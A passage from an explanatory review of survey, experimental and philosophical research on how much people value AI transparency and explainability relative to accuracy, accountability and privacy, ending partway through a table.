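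Practitioners can also value transparency without implementing it. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), practitioners discussed transparency and explainability more often than any other principles. But when they named the principles they had implemented in their projects, only two answers mentioned transparency and explainability, while nine mentioned security and safety. These are too few answers to estimate how common the gap is.

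### How developers handle the tension

Surveys reveal little about why people put one value ahead of another, and Jakesch and colleagues recommend complementing theirs with interviews. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, between February and April 2021. Transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety, 17 for privacy and security, and 13 for accountability. The interviewees had chosen three or four principles relevant to their work, so these counts reflect which principles they dealt with, not how they would rank them.

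Most of the practitioners understood transparency as explaining a system's decisions. One worked on a system that calculated patients' risk scores. At an early meeting, its future users wanted to see the risk profiles behind the scores, and none of them asked how accurate the predictions were. Another practitioner described a system that let users trace a recommendation back to the patient record. Some teams had chosen a slightly less accurate model because they could explain it.

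Privacy could also make it hard to find out who was responsible for a failure, because investigators might need sensitive information that the organisations involved refused to share. Outsiders also can't check a published result when the data behind it is too sensitive to release. One interviewee suggested publishing the algorithm with synthetic data, which consists of invented records with the same statistical properties as the real ones. Outsiders could then test the method without seeing anybody's medical history. They still couldn't find errors in the original records, so this protects privacy but loses some traceability.

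Practitioners often negotiated commercial secrecy with their clients. Some clients wanted to approve publications about their systems, so one team explained at the start of a project that publishing was part of its job. Code was harder to release because, one interviewee said, cleaning it up and maintaining it takes time and money, and publishing it usually reduces its commercial value. In such cases, developers may sincerely support transparency but lack the budget for it.

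Developers also can't control what deployers say. One developer built a system that made recommendations using criteria agreed with the client, but the client then used other criteria to decide. The developer accepted that clients may ignore the recommendations but didn't want them to misrepresent how they reached their decisions. Even perfect documentation of the system would not prevent this, because it would not explain the client's decision.

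Two interviewees doubted that people need transparency for long. One wanted explanations only until he knew the risks, and said he could do without them once a system worked "most of the time". The other compared AI to air travel, in which passengers fly without understanding how an aircraft works.

The comparison is better than it may seem, because passengers rely on engineers, inspectors and accident investigators who do have detailed information. It supports giving users less explanation, but not keeping fewer records or withholding documentation from inspectors. A system that works today may also stop working. Another interviewee warned that a model built on ten-year-old data no longer reflects current disease risks, and people can only notice this if they know which data the developers used. A bank's model can also be right most of the time and still wrongly refuse a particular applicant.

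## Explanation against accuracy: choice experiments and citizens' juries

Some of the Australian developers in the previous section gave up a little accuracy for a model they could explain. The people affected might disagree, because a less accurate model refuses more good borrowers and misses more diseases. Researchers have put this choice to patients, job seekers, taxpayers and two citizens' juries. One major reason their results conflict is that the studies differed widely in how much accuracy people had to give up for an explanation.

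### Danish patients and hospital AI

For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,027 adults from a Danish survey panel chose between whole packages of features. Two focus groups helped the researchers settle on six features of a hospital AI system. Each participant saw 12 screens, each describing three systems, and on each screen picked the best one or "None of these". The systems combined the features in different ways, so participants often had to give up one advantage to get another.

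A statistical model uses these choices to calculate a "part-worth utility" for each version of a feature. A higher number means that version makes a system more attractive. The numbers for each feature add up to zero.

| Feature | Versions and their utilities | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Doctor 1.900; AI system −1.900 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's 1.106; not as good −0.270; none −0.836 | 27.3% |
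| Discrimination | Tested for it 0.602; not tested −0.602 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor 0.267; somewhat better 0.052; equally good −0.319 | 6.6% |
| Task | Diagnosis 0.123; treatment planning −0.123 | 3.0% |
| Illnesses | Only less severe ones 0.060; very severe ones too −0.060 | 1.5% |

Suppose system A explains its decisions as well as a doctor and is as accurate as one, while system B gives no explanation but is significantly more accurate. If they are otherwise identical, A scores 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787 and B scores −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569. Losing the explanation costs 1.942 points, and the largest accuracy gain on offer makes up only 0.586 of them. The standard formula for such models turns the scores into a probability:

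$$P(A) = \frac{e^{0.787}}{e^{0.787} + e^{-0.569}} \approx 0.80$$

So a person with average preferences would choose the explained system about 80% of the time.

Most of the loss occurs when explanations become worse than a doctor's. That change takes away 1.376 points, while removing the explanation entirely takes away only another 0.566, slightly less than the accuracy gain adds. If a hospital can offer only explanations worse than a doctor's, its patients may therefore be about as happy with a more accurate system that offers none.

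Responsibility mattered more than either. An unexplained decision for which a doctor is responsible scores 1.900 − 0.836 = 1.064, while a fully explained one for which the AI system is responsible scores −1.900 + 1.106 = −0.794. But participants may have assumed that a responsible doctor would also check the decision, so the 46.8% probably includes some demand for human control.

The published weights seem to come from dividing each feature's highest utility by the sum of all six highest utilities. Researchers more often use the difference in utility between a feature's best and worst versions, which would give explanation 24.6% and performance 7.4% without changing the order.

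A more serious limitation is that every system in the survey was at least as accurate as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals wouldn't introduce a less accurate one, and they acknowledge that including such systems would probably have changed how much weight respondents gave to performance. Their results show that Danes would rather have an explanation than further improvement once an AI system matches a doctor, but not that they would accept more wrong diagnoses than they get now in return for an explanation. "Significantly better" is also vague, and could mean one more correct diagnosis in a hundred or twenty more.

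*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the Danish survey for 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility had a weight of 31.5%, explanation 27.7%, testing for discrimination 15.9% and the quality of the system's suggestions only about 9%. So the preference for explanation is not unique to Denmark, but this survey didn't offer a system worse than a doctor either.

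*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of dermatology patients in which the two weights were closer, at 26.6% for explainability and 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy. In the survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it decided.

### Seven studies with and without a conflict

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose more directly between explanation and accuracy. They used "interpretability" for what this reference calls explainability, and defined it for participants as the ability to explain a decision in non-technical terms. Their seven studies had 2,475 participants. In the first five, participants rated the importance of an explanation from 1 to 5, and in the last two they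 had to weigh it against accuracy.

| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170, US | Rate 20 uses of AI | Median of 2 for organising pictures, 5 for reviewing parole |
| 258, US | Rate a similar list | Average of 3.70 |
| 246, UK | Rate the same list | Average of 3.68 |
| 84, US | Rate five uses with different stakes and scarcity | High stakes add 0.85, scarcity adds 0.49 |
| 261, US | Rate the five uses for AI that is right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time | Average of at least 3.72 at every level |
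| 112, US | Choose between accuracy and explanation | Accuracy preferred, −0.36 |
| 1,344, US | Same choice, with one combination of stakes and scarcity each | Accuracy preferred, −0.32 |

The five uses were allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving seats to standby passengers. In the vaccine case, the flu was either mild or deadly, and the supply was either plentiful or very limited. People wanted explanations more when the flu was deadly and also when vaccines were scarce, and neither effect depended on the other.

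People wanted explanations however accurate the system was, as long as providing them didn't reduce accuracy. They rated explanations as slightly less important for more accurate systems. In the first study, whether the AI system made the decision or only advised a human made no measurable difference.

In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. High stakes and scarcity, which had made people want explanations more, now moved them further towards accuracy. These results are compatible because, if a flu is deadly, people care more about knowing why somebody else got the vaccine, but they care even more about the vaccine going to the right person.

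The preference for accuracy was far from unanimous. The published test statistics imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, on the accuracy side. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about four in ten favoured explanation. The extra effects of stakes and scarcity were also very small in the largest study, where participants couldn't compare a mild flu with a deadly one.

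The slider probably favoured accuracy, because hardly anyone wants a system that is always wrong, however explainable it is. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy stressed mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more important. The Danish survey had the opposite bias, because even its least accurate system was as good as a doctor.

### Two juries in Manchester and Coventry

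*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The juries had five days, whereas survey participants usually decide within seconds. The jurors listened to expert witnesses, questioned them, discussed the evidence in small groups and voted by secret ballot.

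The jurors considered three systems. System A follows rules that a person can trace from start to end, but it is less accurate than a human expert. System B is as accurate as an expert, and people can find out which factors mattered but not how. System C uses deep learning and is more accurate than an expert, but it gives no explanation. The jurors voted on which system organisations should use to diagnose strokes, match donated kidneys to patients, shortlist job applicants and make decisions about offenders.

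| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: more accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy. They reasoned that a correct diagnosis saves lives and that a better match means fewer rejected kidneys. They also heard that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people only need to know that they have won. Several jurors wanted explanations, but not if they made the system less accurate. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 thought an explanation was very or fairly important, but only three voted for a system that would provide one.

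For recruitment, the jurors gave different reasons. They doubted that there is one best person for a job, so a more accurate ranking seemed less valuable. A rejected applicant could also use an explanation to do better next time. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle option, while in Manchester the votes were split evenly among the three systems.

In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation. Some doubted that AI can predict something as abstract as whether a person will reoffend. Others expected the data to contain past prejudice, which people could find and challenge more easily in a system they could follow. Jurors also thought a clear reason would give officers and offenders something to discuss. A few argued instead that system C would remove the bias of individual officers.

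These reasons suggest distinguishing decisions by whether they have a correct answer that can be checked, which is more precise than separating health care from everything else. Later tests can usually show whether a patient had a stroke, so a claim of 95% accuracy has a clear meaning, but nobody can check in the same way whether a rejected applicant would have been the best employee. Greater accuracy is less useful to people when they doubt that a correct answer exists or that the data contains it.

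The witnesses may have increased the difference. In the health scenarios, the jurors heard from a support worker for stroke patients and from a kidney patient waiting for a donor, whose need is a powerful argument for accuracy. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances. The preferences people expressed in their votes support this, but 36 people and four scenarios are a small basis for removing a right. Even if most patients would do without an explanation, a minority may badly need one, for instance to contest a refused transplant.

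### Tax fraud and the wish for everything at once

*Artificial intelligence ethics by design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2022) reports a survey of 1,099 people in Germany about AI that picks out suspicious tax returns. Participants rated eight versions of the system from 1 to 7, one at a time. For each version, green ticks and red crosses showed which of seven principles it met. Explainability meant that everyone the system flagged would be told why in understandable terms. Accuracy meant that the system made almost no errors.

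On average, accountability, which meant that the tax authority bears full responsibility for any damage from a false accusation, added 0.80 points to a version's rating. Fairness, security and privacy each added 0.66, accuracy 0.64 and explainability 0.57. The seventh feature, letting the system identify suspects without human supervision, added 0.32. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so accountability is clearly ahead of accuracy and explainability, but those two are too close to separate with confidence.

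Kieslich and colleagues conclude that Germans consider the principles about equally important, but their design allows another interpretation. One version met all seven principles, and each of the other seven met three. A new calculation from the published group averages gives the perfect version a rating of about 5.3 and the others an average of 2.8. The gap is roughly 0.6 points for each of the four extra principles, which matches the average weight of a principle in the study. Because nobody rated a version that met five or six, people may value each principle about equally, or they may want all of them and dislike any system that fails several. If they want all of them, the similar weights are little evidence of what they would give up for accuracy.

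The largest of the five groups that Kieslich and colleagues identified fits this second interpretation. It rated the perfect version 6.34 and every other version between 1.91 and 2.28.

| Group | Share | What mattered to them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31% | All seven principles |
| Indifferent | 24% | None very much |
| Safety concerned | 15% | Privacy, security and accountability |
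| Fairness concerned | 15% | Fairness, accuracy and accountability |
| Human in the loop | 14% | Human supervision |

No group singled out explainability, but a tax office that left out explanations could lose the approval of the largest group, which liked only the version with every feature.

The groups are useful descriptions rather than natural types. Kieslich and colleagues chose five groups partly because five were easier to interpret, and other methods of setting the number suggested two, six, eight or eleven. They also excluded 104 people who gave every version the same rating, since those answers contain no preferences to analyse. Counting these people as indifferent would raise that group's share from 24% to about 31%.

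### How the accuracy on offer changes the ranking

Two newer experiments help show how much these results depend on the range of accuracy offered. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between visits to a clinic where AI diagnoses a rash. Unlike the Danish survey, theirs included AI worse than a general practitioner. Compared with this weaker AI, AI as good as a general practitioner raised the chance that people chose a visit by 19.1 percentage points, and AI better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points. Having a clinician present raised it by 18.4 points.

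Performance therefore mattered more than the clinician. But improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1). If Bracic and colleagues had left out the worst AI, and the other effects had stayed the same, the clinician would have mattered more. They didn't test explanation, but its rank in the Danish survey probably also depended on the range of levels tested.

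Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, did include explanation, which they labelled "Transparency" on the screen. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
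|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI advising or screening first | 27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Accuracy had more than twice the effect of an explanation. If each percentage point matters about equally, error rates running only from 10% to 20% would have given accuracy an effect of around 14 points, slightly more than that of an explanation. Statements such as "people care more about accuracy" are therefore incomplete without the size of the difference in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also warn that these effects are not exchange rates, so an employer can't use them to calculate how many wrongful rejections an explanation would excuse.

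The value applicants placed on an explanation barely changed with the error rate, much as in the study by Nussberger and colleagues that varied accuracy from 60% to 90%. This suggests that applicants didn't want explanations only to catch mistakes, since they would then have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. They may also want employers to treat them with respect, though the experiment didn't measure their motives.

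The word "explanation" also meant different things across the studies. The Danes could have an explanation as good as a doctor's, which sounds familiar and useful. British jurors who wanted an explanation in the stroke scenario had to accept a system that was only as good as an expert, or worse. The partial explanation covered only which factors had counted. The slider didn't describe any particular explanation.

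People also answered in different roles. Ploug and colleagues asked participants to imagine AI diagnosing them personally or suggesting a treatment for them. The jurors decided what the National Health Service should choose for everyone, so they had more reason to think about lives saved, doctors' time freed up and kidneys wasted.

Having time to deliberate may also have influenced the jurors, because they could ask what a missed stroke does to a patient and whether anyone would use the explanation. But they didn't vote on the three systems before the hearings, so there is no earlier result to compare with the final vote. Participants in the quick slider studies also favoured accuracy, so deliberation can't be the only reason for the jurors' preference.

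### Whether developers have to choose

Both the juries and the slider were based on the assumption that a more accurate system is harder to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she urged developers to build interpretable models in the first place. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

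The argument is that interpretable models have not proved less accurate than black boxes on fixed datasets, and that they can become more accurate in practice because developers who understand a model can improve it. Suppose a bank's records sometimes list monthly income as annual income. A developer who can read the loan formula may notice that it gives income a strangely low weight, then find and correct the error. With a black box, the same error could stay hidden for years.

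Rudin and her colleagues do accept a trade-off between a formula's accuracy and its size. A formula with two inputs will usually predict less accurately than one with twenty, though a patient reader can follow both. A bank that wants a formula short enough to fit in a letter may therefore lose accuracy, even if a longer but readable formula would predict as well as a neural network.

Ploug and colleagues start from the opposite position, that the best-performing models, such as those that analyse medical images, are currently the most opaque. They accept that new designs could remove this conflict between accuracy and explainability. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Rudin rejects the conflict as a general rule, which doesn't require an equally good interpretable model to exist already for every task. But a hospital choosing a scanner this year is limited to existing models.

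In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a real trade-off between two aims. It must be impossible to satisfy both fully, and the choice must be hard, with each option better in some relevant respect and neither clearly better overall. They argue that when developers specify exactly where and why they will use a model, they can often find a model that satisfies both aims, or see that one option is clearly better for gaining knowledge. Many philosophers disagree and think developers can resolve such conflicts only with moral or social values.

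This is good advice as a first step. A bank could test a readable formula and a neural network on the same 10,000 past loans. If the formula misclassifies 820 borrowers and the network 800, the bank would lose very little accuracy by choosing the formula, and everyone could check the reasons for its decisions. If the formula misclassifies 1,200, the bank has to weigh 400 more mistakes against the interests of people who want to understand or contest a refusal. More careful specification may narrow the gap, but if a gap remains, the bank still has to make a moral judgement about whose interests matter more.

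Both sides also tend to assume that simple models are easier to understand. Researchers tested this on two real policy problems. They checked whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked how well people thought they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but interpretable models weren't easier to understand than black boxes either, possibly because extra information about a model confused people. A bank should therefore test its explanations on applicants even if its formula looks simple to the developers.

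The juries and the slider did not include the option of keeping the most accurate model and adding a method such as SHAP to explain it. Such explanations may misdescribe the model, so people who would give up accuracy for a true explanation might not do so for one of these. People who prefer accuracy might still welcome an imperfect explanation, because adding it would not reduce accuracy.

People who use an AI system may have their own reasons to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the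 explanations. They avoided explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which suggests that they preferred not to know about discrimination.

In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. An explanation can improve the final decision even if the model stays the same, because the loan officer learns when to overrule the model. Anyone who compares only the models' accuracy will miss this benefit, and a bank that lets its loan officers decide whether they need explanations may never discover it.

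## What users, builders and policymakers want transparency for

Most of the surveys so far measured how much people value transparency without asking what they would use it for. Smith and colleagues asked about both, and also covered generative AI such as chatbots, which the older surveys did not. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers, including people who advise on AI policy. They also held a focus group with end-users, whose needs were the least well met, according to the survey.

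The participants lived in 27 countries, but about two thirds were in the United States or South Africa, and a similar share were under 35. The researchers found the policymakers mainly through their own contacts, so this small group may not be typical of people who write AI rules.

### Accuracy and privacy come first

Participants picked which two of six things matter most to them when they use AI tools. In all three groups, the most common choices were being able to trust that the output is accurate and protecting personal data. End-users chose accuracy more often than the other groups did, while builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a tool works.

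About a third of policymakers wanted to know whether an output is AI-generated, compared with 13–15% of end-users and builders. This kind of notice, which came last in the German survey, therefore seems to matter more to policymakers than to the users it is meant to inform. Smith and colleagues object to calling laws such as Article 50 of the EU AI Act "transparency legislation", because the name implies that they have dealt with the whole problem.

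On a second question, about the goals of transparency itself, all three groups put protecting privacy and sensitive information among their top two. End-users and policymakers also put safe and reliable systems in their top two, while builders put fairness there.

Participants in the focus group wanted transparency to help keep their own information private. They wanted to know where a company stores people's prompts, how long it keeps them and what it uses them for. Disclosure often threatens privacy, but a company can answer these questions without revealing anybody's data.

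### The 13 features and the gap score

Smith and colleagues then asked about 13 transparency features. Six are "user-facing", meaning that people may see them while using a tool:

- a label saying that AI produced the output
- an explanation in plain language
- an indication of how confident the system is
- limits on what people should use the system for
- sources
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that guides the model's answers

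The other seven concern how companies build and oversee their systems:

- information on the training data
- public documentation
- reports on social and environmental impact
- independent audits
- benchmarks, which compare the system with others
- privacy information
- recourse, meaning a way to report an error or ask for a review

Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether the AI tool they had used last, or one they used regularly, offered it. They could answer yes, no or unsure. The gap is the difference between the two answers, after putting both on a scale from 0 to 100:

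$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average rating} - 1}{4} - 100 \times \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}}$$

Suppose 100 people give confidence indicators an average rating of 4.4, which converts to 85 on a 0-to-100 scale. If 20 say their tool has them, 40 say it doesn't and 40 are unsure, availability is 20 out of 60, or 33%, and the gap is 52 points. Counting the unsure answers as "no" would lower availability to 20% and raise the gap to 65 points.

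The unsure answers matter most for features that people rarely see. Of the 400 participants, 121 couldn't say whether independent audits were available and 112 couldn't say whether training data information was, compared with 10 to 35 for user-facing features. Someone who doesn't know whether a company commissions audits gets little benefit from them, so leaving out the unsure participants probably makes the gaps for features like audits look too small.

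The score also subtracts a percentage from a rating, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its size hard to interpret. A rating of 80 does not mean that 80% of tools should have the feature. Every group rated every feature about 4 or higher on average, so the gaps differ mostly because availability differs.

### Why end-users have the largest gap

The paper's text gives average gaps of 35 points for end-users, 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers, but a note to one of its figures gives 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0. The table uses the note's numbers, which come with standard errors. They also fit the text's statement that the end-users' gap is "nearly twice" the builders', whereas 35 is slightly more than twice 17.

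| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Average gap | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Current practice meets their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

End-users, builders and policymakers consider the features about equally important, but end-users find far fewer of them. The difference between builders and policymakers is small enough to be due to chance.

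Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that builders have more power over which features companies develop and in what form. Builders may also know better where to look for information. 80% of builders said that privacy information was available, compared with 66% of end-users, although companies usually publish their privacy policies for everyone. Companies need to involve end-users in designing new features if power is the main cause, but moving existing information to where people will see it could help a lot if end-users have trouble finding it.

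Some features, such as confidence indicators, are scarce for everybody. The gap for these indicators was 55 points for end-users, 29 for builders and 30 for policymakers. Smith and colleagues recommend adding them, along with sources and plain explanations. But an indicator is useful only if it is accurate. If a chatbot reports 96% confidence in answers that are correct only 70% of the time, the indicator will make people trust it too much.

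### A question about a headache

All participants also read a chatbot's answer to a question about the location of the magnetic North Pole. End-users then read its answer to a question about a headache that had lasted more than four hours. For each answer, Smith and colleagues recorded which three of the 13 features participants found most useful. If the picks had been random, 23% of participants would have chosen each feature.

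| Feature | North Pole (all participants) | Headache (end-users) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 74% | 66% |
| Sources | 64% | 74% |
| Confidence | 48% | 39% |
| Training data | 20% | 22% |
| Privacy information | 18% | 11% |
| System prompt | 17% | 9% |
| Usage limits | 14% | 44% |
| AI label | 14% | 7% |
| Benchmarks | 10% | 9% |
| Recourse | 8% | 8% |
| Public documentation | 6% | 6% |
| Independent audits | 6% | 4% |
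| Impact reports | 5% | 4% |

Among end-users, the share choosing usage limits rose from 12% for the North Pole question to 44% for the headache question. People who are deciding whether to see a doctor want to know how far they can rely on the answer. But some of the rise may be due to a better statement of limits. The North Pole statement warned against using the system for "final academic claims", which few people would be planning to do. The headache statement advised people to consult a medical professional, which is useful advice in itself.

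How highly end-users valued the AI label depended on how they were asked. They gave it an average of 4.33 out of 5 when they rated it on its own, but only 7% put it among the three most useful features for the headache. They already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them no new information.

Builders had a different second task, choosing a model for a product. The share who picked at least one of the seven features about development and oversight rose from 56% to 77%. People seem to want different information depending on the decision they face, so it is hard to assign transparency a single value, even for one person.

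### Transparency as a means

Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency is a "proethical" condition for other principles, an idea that comes from Turilli and Floridi's *The ethics of information transparency* (2009). Turilli and Floridi point out that disclosure can be morally neutral. For example, a computer that announces a new email discloses information, but nobody's rights depend on it.

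Disclosure matters ethically because of how it relates to other principles, and Turilli and Floridi describe two such relationships. Accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent depend on information. For example, when laptop makers recalled 10 million machines because their batteries could catch fire, the recall could protect only owners who heard about it. Privacy, anonymity and copyright limit who may see or use information. Transparency supports these principles when an organisation explains the limits it applies, as the focus group wanted AI companies to do.

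Transparency can also damage the same principles. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, published financial statements that were comprehensible but false. Turilli and Floridi conclude that organisations should disclose both their information and how they produced it. They also recommend deciding case by case what to publish, because disclosing everything can do as much harm as disclosing nothing.

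If transparency is a means to other goals, people who value it highly can still rank it below those goals. Suppose a loan applicant gives a fair decision a value of 10 and the privacy of their data a value of 6. The bank's disclosures raise the chance of a fair decision by 30 percentage points and the chance of privacy by 20. As a means, the disclosures are worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.2. The applicant will rank transparency below both fairness and privacy, even though they would be worse off without it.

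The wording of a survey can strengthen this effect. The top statement in the German survey, that the system doesn't harm people, describes a result. Someone guaranteed that result would need much less information about the system. In practice, companies can only promise safety, and people need information to check the promise.

Transparency can still rank high when it serves many purposes, because it can then be worth more than any one of those purposes. If the disclosures also raised the applicant's chance of getting a mistake in their file corrected by 50 percentage points, and the applicant valued a correction at 8, transparency would be worth 8.2, more than privacy. Software developers may have ranked transparency third of eight because they have many uses for information about their tools.

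The focus group directly supports the argument. One participant wanted sources "so that we can make sure that the information is accurate", and others gave similar reasons. The survey question about goals is weaker evidence, because asking people what transparency should achieve invites them to treat it as a means. People who think companies owe them information regardless of what it achieves had little chance to say so.

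### Reasons as something owed

Some philosophers think explanations are valuable in themselves. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues for this view on the ground that systems nobody can explain can be dehumanising, while accepting that explanations also help to achieve fairness and accountability.

Lazar's political argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the observation that AI lets fewer people shape more lives. COMPAS, for example, is a secret program that informs US decisions on whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company behind it could influence these decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

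Lazar argues that people who hold this kind of power must not only use it for good ends, but also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. The community must be able to tell whether they meet both conditions. If a state treated its citizens well but made it impossible for them to find out how it reached its decisions, they could not hold it to any rules and would not be its equals in any meaningful sense. People with power therefore owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the person affected.

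Lazar regards being open to inspection as part of what makes power legitimate, much as a signature is part of what makes a contract binding, even though it doesn't make the contract more likely to turn out well. Better results therefore can't simply replace openness, though he allows that a sufficiently important moral goal can override the requirement.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, collects several arguments of this kind. Some are about autonomy, on the grounds that even if two procedures lead to the same outcomes, it matters whether people could influence those outcomes themselves. *No right to an explanation* disputes that such arguments establish a right, and concludes that in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation when an algorithm makes the decision.

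Buijsman thinks that caring about outcomes is also a reason to provide explanations, because a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that he discusses, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. The advice didn't help them because they didn't know when to believe it.

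His solution is to require an explanation of the decision, but not necessarily of the model. Suppose a neural network flags unusual loan applications for an officer, who examines each one and decides for reasons she can state. The applicant gets a true explanation, although nobody can explain the network. If the officer only approves the network's decisions, she has no such reasons.

A ranking can at most show whether people believe they are owed reasons, not whether they are. Most people would rather win a lawsuit than hear why the judge decided against them, but the judge still owes them those reasons. The evidence on what people believe is mixed. The US job seekers seemed to want explanations for more than catching errors, but they may have thought employers owed them reasons or just wanted advice for their next application.

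### Whether people can use what they get

People might also rank transparency low because the disclosures they know are of little use to them. For example, most end-users surveyed by Smith and colleagues had never heard of system cards. Those who had heard of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

Explanations of individual outputs often help people little. Buijsman reviews experiments in which researchers showed people feature attributions or counterfactuals along with an AI system's advice. Participants' decisions hardly improved, and they were no better at predicting what the system would do. In a few studies, people did benefit from explanations that were designed for a particular task and made the advice easier to check.

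It also matters whether people can act on the information. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where companies pay people to do small online tasks, and its design kept workers from sharing information about the jobs. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a tool that let these workers see how particular clients had behaved, so they could work together towards better jobs. By contrast, an organisation can release so much data that nobody can find the important part.

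The Danish hospital experiment fits this account, because explanations lost most of their value as soon as they became worse than a doctor's. But nobody in the ranking surveys was asked whether a useless disclosure had put them off transparency, so the link to the rankings is conjecture. There is also evidence against the link. Notice came last in Germany even though it is the easiest kind of transparency to understand, and end-users rate documentation as important even though most of them don't know the documents that contain it. Poor disclosures probably lower the rank of explanations and documentation, but they can't explain why notice ranks low.

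### Someone to answer for errors

Another possibility is that people would rather have somebody to hold responsible than examine information themselves, which would save them a lot of work. For example, a patient who can hold a doctor responsible doesn't need to understand how the scanner works.

The Danish experiment is the best evidence for this, because a doctor's responsibility had much more weight than an explanation. The largest group in the four-country experiment showed a clear preference only for responsibility. One participant in the focus group asked about AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

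Other results don't fit. When end-users read the answer about the headache, only 8% put recourse among the three most useful features and 4% chose audits. The German statement that vendors should bear the consequences of mistakes ranked tenth of 11. The headache result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "recourse" meant a link for reporting a problem or requesting a review, with no promise of compensation for a wrong answer. A review would also come too late for someone deciding whether to see a doctor that evening.

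So people seem to prefer responsibility to transparency when an identifiable professional accepts responsibility for a serious decision, but not in general. Holding someone responsible still requires some transparency. A patient who wants to hold the doctor responsible has to know there was an error, and a court needs records to find out who made it.

### Whether people take transparency for granted

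People may also leave transparency out of their top choices because they assume they will get it anyway. Similarly, hotel guests rarely name running water as their main reason for choosing a hotel, but they would complain if it had none.

Barthwal, Campbell and Shrestha (2025) provide evidence against the simplest version of this idea in *Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI*. They analysed answers from 151 people aged 16 to 19, 127 parents and educators, and 146 AI professionals. The table shows three of their average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

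| | Aged 16–19 | Parents and educators | AI professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of transparency about data use | 4.19 | 4.35 | 4.17 |
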